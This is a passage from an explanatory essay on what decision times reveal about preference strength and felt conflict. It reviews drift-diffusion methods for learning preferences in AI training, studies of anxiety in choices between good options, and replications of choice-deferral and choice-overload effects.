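Mara's record fails the condition in both directions because her fastest orders are all Italian, but most of her orders are Thai. We therefore can't draw a conclusion from the theorem, which is better than drawing the wrong one from a simple count. To reach the right conclusion, we would need to know how much faster she chooses when the gap is 3 than when it is 1.

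If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that a person has never compared directly. Suppose someone usually chooses both Thai and Italian over pizza. We find the time within which she has chosen Thai in half of all her decisions between Thai and pizza, and do the same for Italian and pizza. She prefers the option with the shorter time. Participants in Gates and colleagues' second experiment reasoned in roughly this way, though from only one decision of each kind.

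Both results require many repetitions of the same choice, because they compare whole distributions of response times. They also assume that, on each occasion, a single number describes how much better one option is than the other. If Ines split her orders evenly and took equally long over both meals, the condition would hold in both directions, and we would conclude that she was indifferent.

### Learning from fewer answers

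Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between two options, and several research groups have tried to learn more from each choice by recording how long it took.

In an early example, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, considered a system that must find a person's favourite among many options by asking about pairs within a limited total time. The system describes each option by its features, such as price and spiciness, and learns how much weight the person gives to each feature. For each pair, it divides the average choice by the average decision time to get v/b, the drift relative to the boundary. It then fits the feature weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression.

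The analysis shows that response times add more information, relative to choices alone, when drift is stronger. With the boundary at 1 and a drift of v, the information in one choice is proportional to 1 − tanh²(v). If we know the boundary and also record the decision time, the information can rise to tanh(v)/v on the same scale.

| Drift | Choice alone | Choice and time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
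| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 34 |

Someone with a drift of 2 picks the same option 98% of the time, so another identical choice adds little information, but its speed still shows whether the preference is strong or very strong. A shop whose customers skip nearly every product could use response times to learn which ones they almost bought. Recording the time adds nothing at a drift of zero, so response times improve estimates of relative value most for people with clear preferences and least for people like Tom and Ines.

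Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets, then simulated how those people would answer the system's questions. In all three datasets, the system picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times. This benefit remained when the system had no information about how much of each response time was spent on reading and tapping. A rival approach that concentrated on near-ties did worse, partly because near-ties take longer to answer. But the simulated people followed the same model that the method assumes, so they could not be slow for any reason the model leaves out.

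The method needs repeated answers to the same question, which large training datasets rarely contain. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with this by first predicting how long people take on average over each pair. The simplest approach would then choose the strength of preference r that minimises the average of

(Y − r t)²

where Y is +1 or −1 for the choice and t is the predicted time. But if the prediction is 10% too long, r comes out about 9% too small. Sawarni and colleagues therefore add a correction that uses the actual time T and a rough first estimate of the preference, r₀:

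(Y − (T − t) r₀ − r t)²

The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r₀. If t and r₀ are both 10% too high, the final estimate is off by about 0.9%.

Sawarni and colleagues simulated answers to 2,000 pairs at various decision boundaries. Compared with learning from choices alone, their method reduced the squared error in estimated preferences by 29% to 50%. The loss from picking worse options afterwards fell less, by 14% to 20%, because a system can estimate the strength of a preference wrongly and still pick the right option. In another test, they used images from a real dataset but generated the choices and response times with an existing scoring model and a drift-diffusion simulation.

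### What happened with real annotators

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption, using only the order of response times rather than converting seconds into strength of preference. It sorts each annotator's answers from fastest to slowest and trains a model to reproduce that order, so that quicker choices correspond to larger differences in value. If an annotator takes 1.2 seconds over one pair and 2.3 over another, the method treats the first preference as stronger. It never compares times between annotators, so it doesn't matter if one is twice as fast as another at everything.

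On simulated data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match a model that used only choices. Kaufmann and colleagues then applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The researchers ranked each annotator's response times separately and only among texts of similar length, but the version that used response times still performed poorly.

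The same ranking method did work when it ranked comparisons by how much four annotators agreed with each other, raising the score on a separate test by 3 percentage points over the choice-only model. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. So the method could learn from strength of preference, but the recorded times were not a useful measure of it.

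One likely reason is that annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and write justifications. The response time included all of this, so an annotator with a very clear preference could take a long time because she had a lot to write. A simpler task might give better results. But an assistant that times people during ordinary conversations would face a similar problem, because people read, think and type in the same interval.

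### Averages over people who disagree

Training data usually combine answers from many people, which raises the same difficulty as Mara's changing tastes. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly prefer answer A, with a drift of 0.5, while the other 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. If everyone has a boundary of 1, A wins 52% of comparisons. A model trained on choices alone would estimate a slight average preference for A, but the true average drift is −0.25, in favour of B.

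Echenique and colleagues' method from the previous section recovers this average from anonymous data, even if each person answers only once. It scores each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies the score by a weight that depends on how long the choice took, and averages the results. The drift-diffusion model determines the weight, which for fast decisions is close to b/t − 1/b, where b is the boundary and t is the decision time. When b is 1, the weights are as follows.

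| Decision time | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

In the example, the annotators who prefer B usually answer faster, so their choices count for more. Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected result equals the average drift for any distribution of individual drifts.

The weights depend on the boundary. To estimate it from the rarity of very fast decisions, the method computes L(λ), the average of exp(−λt) over all decisions, which for large λ depends almost entirely on the fastest ones. The boundary is then approximately

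[ln L(λ) − ln L(4λ)] / √(2λ)

For people with no preference and a boundary of 1, setting λ to 8 gives (−3.307 + 7.307) / 4, or 1.00. A simpler formula that uses only L(8) would give 0.83.

The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If they don't, then with enough data the estimate settles on the lowest boundary in the group, so the hastiest annotators determine it for everyone. Suppose a few people have a boundary of 0.5 and the rest have a boundary of 2. The method would use weights suited to 0.5, which are close to zero for any decision that takes longer than half a unit of time. People with a boundary of 2 rarely decide that quickly, so their preferences would have almost no effect on the average. Echenique and colleagues note that the error is small if the boundaries are similar, and suggest separate estimates for groups that might differ in caution, for instance because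 they used different interfaces.

One test of the method used real response times from an existing experiment in which 98 people chose between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. Each person's preferences were estimated from their own choices and then averaged. The goal was to recover this average from a random sample of decisions, without knowing who made them. Error was measured as the angle between the estimated and average weights on money and delay. With 5,000 decisions, the error was about 4 degrees using response times and between 6 and 7 degrees using choices alone. The improvement is consistent but modest, since choices alone already came close. The decisions were also short and uniform, unlike comparisons of long texts.

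### Other reasons for being slow

Critics have long objected that response times do not show what kind of thinking took place. Some psychologists have treated fast choices as intuitive and slow ones as deliberate, and concluded, for example, that generosity comes naturally. In 2015, Ian Krajbich, Björn Bartling, Todd Hare and Ernst Fehr criticised this reasoning. Once they accounted for how close the options were in value, neither selfish nor generous choices were systematically faster. By changing the amounts of money at stake, they could reproduce, remove or reverse the reported link between speed and selfishness.

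The critique supports the idea that speed reflects strength of preference, but it also gives reason for caution in relying on that idea. The earlier researchers wrongly assumed that speed had only one cause, and an assistant that attributed every slow answer to a weak preference would make the same kind of mistake. Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge that people may sometimes work through a problem logically, so one researcher could take a long response time to mean that someone is very well informed, while another could take it to mean that they have no evidence either way. Their own data come from decisions that took one to three seconds on average.

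Differences in caution between people are easier to handle when the assistant knows who is answering, because it can then compare each response time only with others from the same person, as Kaufmann and colleagues do. This does not help if someone is careful on Monday and rushed on Friday, and the test with crowdworkers shows that it may not be enough even with plenty of data.

Reading and typing time can seriously distort an estimate. With λ at 25, a constant delay of 0.3 units would raise the boundary estimated by Echenique and colleagues' standard formula from 1 to about 4.2. They derive a version that removes a constant delay by comparing three values of λ instead of two, but they used the standard formula in their experiments. Delays that vary between people or questions remain an unsolved problem. For language, they suggest including text length among the features that can affect the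 drift, but they did not test this on real text comparisons.

Distraction affects the methods to different degrees. Suppose someone makes twenty decisions that average one second each, and a phone call adds twenty seconds to one of them. The average doubles, so Li and colleagues' ratio would halve the estimated strength of preference. In Kaufmann and colleagues' method, the interrupted decision would only move to the bottom of that person's ranking. Konovalov and Krajbich's method relies on the slowest 10% of decisions, which here would be only two, including the interrupted one. Li and colleagues name unreliable attention among crowdworkers as a limitation and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out bad data, but few people would accept eye-tracking from a delivery app.

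People might also delay on purpose. Gates and colleagues describe a bargaining experiment in which participants inferred their opponents' preferences from response times and used what they learned. Anyone who expects this has a reason to disguise their speed, and Konovalov and Krajbich point out that customers might do so to hide how much they value a product. Users would soon learn to delay if an app offered discounts to people who hesitated. None of the methods described here corrects for deliberate delays.

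### A weak preference can still be a painful choice

All of these methods estimate how much better one option is than another, and some also estimate how cautious the person is. None of them estimates how the person feels while choosing.

This matters most when someone takes a long time over something important. A person who spends weeks choosing between two cities may care a great deal about the decision, but if neither city is clearly better, her drift is close to zero. Echenique and colleagues' method would give her choice almost no weight. That is reasonable for deciding which city to recommend to people on average, but we would be wrong to conclude that the decision hardly mattered to her.

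An assistant also cannot use speed to measure distress. In a study by Leng and colleagues, people given a deadline chose faster but did not report less conflict. And Tom might spend twenty minutes reading menus because he enjoys it. If an app recorded that Ines took half an hour to order, the record might correctly indicate that neither meal was much better for her, but it would not show that the half-hour was unpleasant.

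## Do people feel conflict when all their options are good?

Researchers have to ask people how a choice feels, because response times don't show it. Shenhav and Buckner (2014), in *Neural correlates of dueling affective reactions to win-win choices*, asked people how they felt about choices between products they could actually receive. The choices people felt best about also made them most anxious.

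### The most positive choices were also the most anxious

In the first experiment, 42 young adults bid on more than 300 products to show how much they wanted each one. One to three days later, they chose between pairs of these products in a brain scanner. Twenty pairs contained two products they valued little (low–low), twenty contained two they valued highly (high–high), and twenty contained one of each (low–high). They had 1.5 seconds per pair and knew they would receive their choice from one pair, picked at random. After the scan, they saw every pair again and rated on five-point scales how positive and how anxious they had felt.

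| Pair | Positive feeling | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Low–low | Lowest | Lowest |
| Low–high | High | Low |
| High–high | Highest | Highest |

The low–high pairs show that the two feelings have different causes. Someone choosing between a product she loves and one she hardly wants can look forward to a good outcome and choose easily. Positive feeling depended mostly on the value of the best product, while anxiety also depended on how good the alternative was. Paul's two poor restaurants are a low–low pair, while Tom and Ines each face a high–high pair. On average, people felt more anxious with high–high pairs than with low–low pairs.

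Participants may have been anxious because the products surprised them, or because they did not realise how little they could lose by choosing wrongly. Shenhav and Buckner checked this with another 42 people, who saw a cue before each pair telling them which type was coming. They knew in advance that they valued both products about equally, yet they reported the same pattern of feelings. Even before they saw the products, they felt most anxious about high–high choices. Telling Ines that both dinners are good and that she can't go far wrong may therefore do little to calm her.

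### More good options increased anxiety but not pleasure

In a follow-up experiment, 22 people chose from two or six products with no time limit. They felt more anxious with six, especially when all six were good. The number of products didn't detectably change how positive they felt, although a study of 22 people could easily miss a small effect.

This experiment also tested an explanation based on opportunity cost, which is the value of the best option a person gives up. In a guest post for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Shenhav gives the example of choosing an iPod over a camera and losing the value of the camera. If each product is worth 8 to someone, the best one she gives up is worth 8 whether she chooses from two or six, so opportunity cost alone would not make her more anxious with six. Shenhav and Buckner think the extra anxiety comes from conflict between more possible responses.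 But people may also feel that they are losing every product they don't take. Those products are worth 8 in total with two options and 40 with six, so this explanation fits the result equally well.

An assistant that measured choice by entropy would rate the larger set as better. If someone is equally likely to pick any of the products, her entropy rises from 1 bit with two products to 2.58 bits with six. The log-sum-exp formula also gives a gain, of 1.10 units of utility if τ is 1. That gain could be real for someone like Mara, whose tastes vary. The ratings don't rule this out, because participants rated how they felt about choosing, not how much they later enjoyed the product. But neither formula subtracts anything for the added anxiety.

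### Anxious choices were less stable

After rating their feelings, participants had an unexpected chance to change their minds. They could keep their original choice, switch to the other product, or call it a toss-up and settle it with a coin flip. Their answers affected which product they took home.

Among the high–high pairs, people more often reversed the choices that had made them more anxious. They also took longer to reconsider those choices and felt less confident in their final decision, even when Shenhav and Buckner accounted for whether they had switched. Decision time, the likelihood of reversal and the likelihood of running out of time could not together explain why high–high choices caused more anxiety, so the anxiety was not just a by-product of slow or error-prone decisions.

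This is a problem for an assistant that treats varied behaviour as a sign of choice. In these experiments, people were more likely to choose inconsistently between two good products when choosing had made them anxious. Someone like Tom could also switch happily, and we can't tell from the study how many of the reversals were happy ones. The order of the questions may also have contributed to the link with anxiety. Participants rated their anxiety about the pairs before they decided whether to switch, and recalling that a choice had made them anxious may have led some to doubt that choice.

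Across the 84 people in the two scanner experiments, those who were generally more anxious also felt more anxious about high–high choices (a correlation of 0.24) and reversed them more often (0.29). People who usually look for the best option rather than settle for a good enough one also reported more anxiety (0.26), but they did not reverse their choices more often, so their anxiety would not show in a record of their choices. All these correlations are weak. General anxiety, for instance, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how anxious people felt about high–high choices.

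### Liking the options and struggling to choose

The brain scans support the idea that positive feeling and anxiety are separate reactions. Activity in lower parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and striatum, which respond to how rewarding something is, increased with positive feeling, while activity in the upper parts, which are involved in selecting actions, increased with anxiety. One of these upper regions, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, was also more active during choices that people later reversed. The second scanner experiment replicated these results. However, activity in the two sets of regions was correlated, so the separation is incomplete.

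In *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* (2024), Frömer, Nassar and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp to study the timing of these reactions. Participants chose between pairs of products and later rated how much they had liked each pair, how anxious they had felt while choosing and how confident they were in their decision. Frömer and colleagues combined these ratings with the products' values and found two main dimensions: how much people liked the pair as a whole and how hard it was to choose between the two products. Activity related to liking was tied to when the products appeared and peaked about 0.7 seconds later, while activity related to difficulty was tied to the response and peaked more than half a second before it.

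Neither signal rose steadily before people responded, as we would expect if it tracked the running total of evidence in the drift-diffusion model. People's behaviour still fitted that kind of model, since they chose faster and more consistently when the products differed more in value. A model can therefore predict choices and response times well without its variables matching anything researchers have measured in the brain.

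### Conflict falls when people can keep more options

If people feel conflict because choosing one good thing means giving up another, they should feel less of it when they can have both. Leng and colleagues tested this in six studies with 565 people in total. In the first, described earlier, participants picked their favourite of four products faster when they could take more afterwards. They also rated their conflict on a five-point scale, averaging 2.61 when they could take only one product and 2.15 when they could take more.

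The fall was largest when all four products were good and close to zero when all four were poor. Leng and colleagues' explanation is that permission to take more solved the problem for people choosing among good products, who were torn because they wanted more than one. It did not help people choosing among poor products, who wanted none of them but still had to take one.

To test this explanation, the researchers reversed the task. Another 98 people started with all four products and had to remove the one they wanted least. On half the trials, they could then remove as many of the others as they liked. This time the extra freedom reduced conflict mainly when the products were poor, because people could remove all of them. It helped little when the products were good, because people still had to give one up.

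The table compares these two changes with the three-second deadline from another of the studies.

| Change | Average time for first choice | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Can take more products | 2.87 s → 2.57 s | 2.61 → 2.15 |
| Can remove more products | 3.11 s → 2.97 s | 2.25 → 2.17 |
| Has only three seconds | 2.66 s → 1.73 s | 2.56 → 2.58 |

The deadline saved the most time but did not reduce conflict. It also made people slightly less accurate, as the share who picked their highest-rated product fell from 46% to 43%. And it removed about half of the relief people usually get from having a clear favourite.

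An assistant that measured only efficiency would favour the deadline. Leng and colleagues calculated a reward rate by dividing the value of the chosen product by the time taken to choose it. The deadline raised this rate by 25%, from 3.55 to 4.44, while letting people take more products raised it by only 12%, from 3.12 to 3.48. If a delivery app were judged by the value of meals ordered per minute, it would do better by showing Ines a countdown than by making half portions of both meals easy to order, even though the countdown would probably leave her just as torn.

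Letting people take more also has a drawback. When people could take or keep several products, those who felt more conflict about a set ended up with more products from it. They also kept a slightly larger share of products that they had rated below their own average. So if Ines orders both dinners, she may be avoiding a decision, though an app could easily interpret the larger order as delight with the menu.

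### Speed and conflict come apart

The first study by Leng and colleagues also shows why response time is a poor measure of conflict. Participants chose faster when the four products were better overall, but they felt more conflict when the products' overall value was low or high than when it was in between.

| Overall value of the set | Speed of choice | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Slow | High |
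| Middling | In between | Low |
| High | Fast | High |

These patterns remain after accounting for relative value, so they don't just reflect some sets having a clearer favourite than others. People also felt more conflict overall when choosing from better sets than from worse ones.

Suppose both of Ines's restaurants hire better chefs and their meals improve equally. She would probably order a little faster but feel more torn. An app that used ordering speed to measure ease would rate her Friday choice as easier, even though she felt more conflict.

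Response time can still be a sign of conflict. When one product was much better than the rest, people chose faster and felt less conflict. Time and conflict therefore move together when relative value changes or when poor options become middling, but they move in opposite directions when middling options become excellent. To interpret a fast choice, an assistant would need to know roughly how good the options were, and an entropy-based assistant lacks this information.

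In the removal study, people who had to pick the product they wanted least chose faster from poor sets than from good ones. Speed therefore depends on whether the options suit the question. Tom might choose quickly between two excellent restaurants but take much longer to decide which to delete from his list of favourites.

Shenhav and Buckner's participants felt least anxious about pairs of low-value products, whereas Leng and colleagues' participants felt more conflict about poor sets than about middling ones. One possible reason for the difference is that Shenhav and Buckner asked about anxiety, while Leng and colleagues asked about conflict. A person can feel reluctant to take either of two unwanted products without being anxious about which one she gets. Also, only Leng and colleagues included sets of middling value, so only they could have found a low point in the middle. If conflict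 rises for poor options, some people with Paul's restaurants would be torn rather than indifferent, and a better restaurant would help them more than advice on how to choose.

### Are good options easier to tell apart?

People may choose quickly between good options because they are better at telling good options apart, in which case a quick choice would still indicate a clear preference. But a quick choice would be much weaker evidence of a clear preference if something else sped it up, such as weaker competition between the options or less caution.

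Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue for the first explanation in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*. Many theories predict the opposite because they assume people notice the difference between $1 and $2 more easily than the difference between $11 and $12. The researchers tested this by having 44 people choose between snacks, 50 between abstract images, and 70 between arrays of coloured squares whose point values they had learned. The experimenters set the squares' values, so the results for the squares could not come from people using the top of a rating scale differently from the bottom.

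In all three experiments, people chose faster between high-value options than between middling ones with the same difference in value. They also picked the better option more often, although this effect was clear for snacks and images but less certain for squares. A drift-diffusion model fitted to the data had a higher drift rate for a given difference in value when the options were good.

Shevlin and colleagues also told participants before some blocks of trials how valuable the coming options would be. This information slowed choices between high-value options relative to middling ones, although this slowing was statistically clear only for the images. The information should have sped those choices up if people choose quickly between good options because either would satisfy them. People seem to have taken more care when they knew the options were good, even though the difference between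 a right and a wrong choice was no larger than in other blocks. That is closer to Ines's attitude than to Tom's.

Pirrone and Tsetsos (2022) questioned this interpretation in a letter, *On multiple sources of value sensitivity*. According to the response from Shevlin and colleagues, Pirrone and Tsetsos argued that people may be more motivated when the options are good, without being any more sensitive to differences in value. They also suspected that grouping trials by value had made participants pay attention to how good the options were.

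Shevlin and colleagues replied that the first distinction hardly matters for their purposes, since both accounts predict the same behaviour. They added that greater motivation would itself need explaining, because participants gained no more by choosing correctly between good options than between poor ones. To answer the second criticism, they ran another experiment in which 52 people saw only blocks that mixed all levels of value. These participants were also faster and more accurate when the options were better.

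The distinction matters more for an assistant than it did for Shevlin and colleagues. If an exciting menu makes a person hurry or concentrate, the extra speed comes from the menu as a whole and does not show how much she prefers one dish to another.

### What 40 datasets show about speed and accuracy

More recent evidence supports the finding about speed but not the one about accuracy. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets in which people chose between two options at their own pace. Pirrone also co-wrote the critical letter, but the 40 datasets include the data from Shevlin and colleagues' experiments and 12 datasets from studies not designed to examine overall value.

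People chose reliably faster between better options in 19 of the 21 datasets about preferences, such as choices between snacks or posters. They were slower in one and showed no difference in the other. Accuracy was much less consistent. It rose reliably in five of the 21 and fell in two, with a borderline fall in a third. Across all 40 datasets there was no reliable overall effect on accuracy, though people were less accurate at judging which of two lights was brighter when both were bright.

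Choices between two options of equal value were the most informative, because neither option is better and people can't choose faster by being better at spotting the better one. They still chose about 4% faster for each standard deviation increase in overall value. Two snacks with the same rating probably differ slightly in value to the person choosing, but Pirrone and colleagues found the same speeding in tasks with abstract symbols whose values the experimenters had assigned. Being better at telling options apart may contribute to the speeding in some tasks, but it can't fully explain it.

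Pirrone and colleagues show in simulations that a leaky competing accumulator model could account for the mixed results. In the simulations where the decision boundary falls over time, better options always speed up choices but can make them more or less accurate, depending on the model's other settings. This flexibility helps the model explain past data but also makes it harder to prove wrong.

The effect is small. In the preference datasets, raising overall value by one standard deviation shortened a choice by about 4.5%, or less than 0.15 seconds for a three-second decision. An app could not use this difference to judge from a single choice how good a person found the options. Overall value could still bias an estimate averaged over many orders. An app that inferred strength of preference from speed would tend to overestimate how strongly people preferred one excellent restaurant to another.

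The effect may also depend on how an app presents its options. When the options were numbers or numerical gambles, Pirrone and colleagues found that higher overall value hardly sped up choices at all. Shevlin and colleagues suggest that larger numbers may take longer to process. Higher overall value might therefore affect someone comparing star ratings and prices differently from someone looking at photographs of food.

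### How far do these findings apply to Ines?

Most of these choices involved consumer goods, took a few seconds, and caused mild feelings. In Leng and colleagues' first study, the average conflict ratings were below the midpoint of the scale, even when participants could take only one product. In many of the experiments, participants did not receive what they chose, although the same pattern appeared among a subset whose choices had real consequences. Ines went back and forth for half an hour, which is a much stronger reaction than these experiments were designed to produce.

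The timing of the ratings is another weakness. Shenhav and Buckner asked people to remember how they had felt, and someone who sees two attractive products again might report what she feels now. In a preregistered follow-up, Leng and colleagues had people rate their conflict immediately after their first choice, before they could take anything else, and the results were the same. They also repeated the taking and removing studies without a time limit and again found that extra freedom gave the most relief with good products when people were taking and with poor products when they were removing.

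Averages also don't show how many people felt no conflict. Leng and colleagues excluded participants whose conflict ratings hardly varied, which could have removed people like Tom, who find every choice easy. The main patterns held when the researchers put the excluded participants back in, but this doesn't show what share of people are like him.

The ratings also don't show why someone felt torn. Shenhav and Buckner matched products by how much people had bid for them, but a person could bid equally for two products because they liked both equally or because they could not compare them. An anxiety rating can distinguish Ines from Tom even though their choices between the same two restaurants cannot. But her rating would not show whether her preferences are incomplete or whether she ranks the meals equally and hates giving one up.

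The evidence on conflict is also narrower than the evidence on speed. Dozens of datasets from many laboratories show that people choose faster between better options, but Shenhav is an author of every study of felt conflict described here. The U-shaped curve in particular would be more convincing if other groups replicated it with different goods and higher stakes. A person choosing between two attractive job offers has far more to lose than someone choosing between a camera and an iPod, so she may well feel more conflict, and her anxiety could last much longer than an experimental session.

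## When does difficulty in choosing lead to delay, avoidance or lasting distress?

Ines ends her half-hour with a meal because she has to eat. Someone who does not have to choose can put the decision off, look for more options or keep what she already has. Tversky and Shafir argued in *Choice under Conflict* (1992) that people do these things more often when the options are hard to rank.

### How an attractive rival can drive people away

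Shafir (2003), in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*, describes an experiment in which researchers showed participants a list of twelve gambles and then offered them two. Half the participants faced a hard choice, between a 65% chance of winning $15 and a 30% chance of winning $35. The other half faced an easy one, between the same 65% chance of $15 and a 65% chance of $14. Everyone could take one of the two gambles or pay $1 to add a third, picked at random from the list. People paid 64% of the time when the choice was hard and 40% when it was easy.

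A fixed ranking of the options cannot explain this. Someone who takes the $15 gamble in the easy choice must prefer it to paying for a search. The same gamble is available in the hard choice, so she should not pay to search there either. If anything, people should search less when the choice is hard, because the $35 gamble that a search might have turned up is already on offer.

In the second experiment, 80 students earned $1.50 for filling out a questionnaire. Half of them could swap the money for a metal pen that cost just over $2. The other half could swap it for that pen or for a pair of plastic pens that cost about the same. Of the students offered only the metal pen, 25% kept the money, compared with 53% of those offered both options.

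Anyone who prefers the metal pen to the money can still choose it when the plastic pens are also offered, so adding them should never make more people keep the money. Tastes that vary from day to day can't explain such an increase either, because a new option cannot move the money up a person's ranking on any given day. Softmax choice also predicts a change in the wrong direction. If both offers were equally attractive, it would predict that the share keeping the money falls from 25% to about 14%.

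Incomplete preferences could produce this result. Under Gerasimou's dominant-choice model, a student who likes both kinds of pen but cannot rank them might take either one if it is the only pen offered, but take neither if she has to choose between them.

The second offer gives every student one more option, yet twice as many students took the money. This would be awkward for an assistant that helps people by giving them more choices.

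People can also avoid a hard comparison by choosing another option instead of delaying. Shafir describes an experiment in which neurologists and neurosurgeons decided which patient should have surgery first. When the patients were a man in his seventies and a woman in her early fifties, 38% chose the man. When a second, very similar woman was added, 58% chose him, which spared them from ranking the two women. If Ines ordered a pizza to avoid deciding between Thai and Italian, her app would record what looks like a clear preference for pizza.

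### The effect has not held up well

In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) ran 40 replications of this kind of experiment with 26,703 participants in total. They compared how often people put off choosing when two options involved a trade-off with how often they did so when there was only one option, or when one of the two was plainly better. They also compared difficult trade-offs with easy ones. The results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate, and the researchers conclude that a robust link between conflict and deferral has yet to be shown.

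That evidence deserves more weight than the original percentages because the replications averaged more than 650 participants each, while the difference in the pen experiment comes to about 11 students. The 53% is best treated as an illustration of what conflict might do.

The replications tested whether giving people a harder choice makes them defer. They did not settle whether people who already feel badly torn put decisions off. Dhar (1997) linked deferral to people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Someone who sees only a small difference between two options may hesitate because that difference could easily reverse. In that study, how close the options were had less effect on deferral when people had first practised making monetary trade-offs among them. If this is right, a trade-off that a researcher calls difficult may be easy for anyone who has made it before, which could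 partly explain why the results vary so much.

### Two explanations of how people come to defer

In 2006 Busemeyer and colleagues added deferral to a relative of the drift-diffusion model by treating it as a further option that competes with the rest. Bhatia and Mullett (2016), in *The dynamics of deferred decision*, use a different idea, which Jessup and colleagues had proposed in 2009. Evidence builds up as usual, but if no option has reached its threshold by a certain time, the person gives up. Write S for the time she would need to choose and T for her time limit. Then

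probability of deferral = P(T < S)

and she stops at S or T, whichever comes first.

If we apply this to the diners' earlier boundaries, with a limit of 4 units of time, Ines, who has a drift of zero and a boundary of 2, would give up on about 37% of Fridays. Tom, with a boundary of 0.5, would almost never give up, and neither would Paul. That seems wrong for Paul, since his restaurants are poor. In a race model, though, poor options take longer to reach the threshold, so they lead to more deferral.

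Bhatia and Mullett showed that a model of how attention moves between the features of the options, combined with a time limit, could reproduce eight published findings about deferral. That result is now weaker evidence for their model because later replications have raised doubts about some of those findings. One is the effect of a plainly better option, which the 2023 replications called into question. Three others, about how a chance to defer changes which option people pick, come from a single study. In a forthcoming commentary, Evangelidis reports nine preregistered replications of that study, and they support only some of its hypotheses.

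Bhatia and Mullett's own experiment is better evidence. Each of 58 people saw the same 100 pairs of popular films twice, once when they had to choose a film and once when they could press a key to say they couldn't decide. When they could defer, they did so 23% of the time, more often when they had given both films low ratings or had rated them about equally.

| Situation | Average time |
|---|---|
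| Had to choose, from a pair the person deferred in the other round | 2.58 s |
| Had to choose, from a pair the person did not defer | 1.87 s |
| Could defer, but chose a film | 1.52 s |
| Could defer, and did | 1.73 s |

We would expect this pattern if people limit how long they spend on each choice. They give up on the pairs that would have taken them longest, so the choices they do make are quick. The average deferral took less time than the same person would have needed to decide.

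Deferring had little consequence in that experiment because the next pair just appeared. In Su, Leng and Shenhav's *Characterizing the Causes, Dynamics, and Consequences of Choice Deferral* (2023), participants knew they would have to return to every set of products they put off. Even so, 45 of the 56 deferred, on about a fifth of the sets. They deferred more earlier in the session and when the products were similar in value, but the strongest predictor was a low average value across the products in a set.

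The speed of deferral also counts against a time limit. If people defer because a choice is taking too long, they should be slow to put off poor sets. Participants who were willing to defer put off poor sets faster than good ones. Su and colleagues therefore suggest that people judge the set as a whole against a personal standard. In their model, the evidence for choosing now builds up at the rate

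drift = d × (value of the set − standard)

where d is how sharply the person tells the two apart. A set far below the standard gives a strongly negative drift and a quick deferral. The standard depends on the task: when participants had to remove the product they liked least, they put off good sets instead of poor ones.

On this account, Paul would close the app almost at once. Ines, who has two good restaurants, would rarely defer unless her standard were very high. On the time-limit account, Ines would be the one who gives up, after a long look at both menus. *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Choice Deferral* (Oberbauer, Su and colleagues) describes an eye-tracking experiment designed to compare the two accounts by examining whether people who may defer look at products as they do when picking a favourite or as they do when judging a whole set. Both processes could exist, in which case a quick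 skip would suggest poor options and a slow one would suggest trouble deciding. But that is a guess, and the experiments behind it are small and use choices that take a few seconds.

### Other reasons to wait

People also defer a decision because it matters. Across seven experiments, *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* found that people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect held regardless of how much the options conflicted, and disappeared only when one option was clearly better. Someone who waits a day before answering a mortgage offer may be following a habit of making big decisions slowly, without feeling torn.

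Indecisiveness can also look like a preference for flexibility. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* shows that, under the usual assumptions about how people choose between menus, even slight indecisiveness makes a person who follows the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open" behave as if she values flexibility. Suppose Ines could delete one of her two restaurants from the app and declines. An assistant might conclude that she enjoys having both, when she keeps them because she cannot decide which to delete. So asking people whether they would like more options does not fully settle whether their varied behaviour comes from indecision or from liking several options.

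The option to defer can also make choosing take longer. In *The framing of choice nudges prolonged processing*, people picked their favourites from 80 pictures of food that appeared one at a time. When they could mark a picture as "wait" instead of accepting or rejecting it, they spent longer on the task overall, and longest on the pictures they marked "wait". The film experiment had the opposite result, possibly because a deferred film pair was gone for the rest of that round, while people who marked a food as "wait" still had it in mind as a candidate.

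### Do long menus put people off?

In the best-known study of large menus, published in 2000, Iyengar and Lepper set up a tasting booth in an upscale grocery store. Shafir reports that when the booth offered 6 jams, 40% of shoppers stopped, and 30% of those bought a jar. When it offered 24, 60% stopped, but only 3% of those bought one.

The larger display attracted more people, and some of the extra visitors may have been casual browsers. That could explain part of the fall from 30% to 3%, but not all of it, because about 12 of every 100 passing shoppers bought jam from the small display and about 2 from the large one.

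In 2010, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd combined the results of 50 experiments on choice overload and found an average effect close to zero. The results varied widely between experiments, so the number of options may still matter in some cases. A long menu can help people by including something they love, but it can also make choosing harder, and the two effects may cancel out on average.

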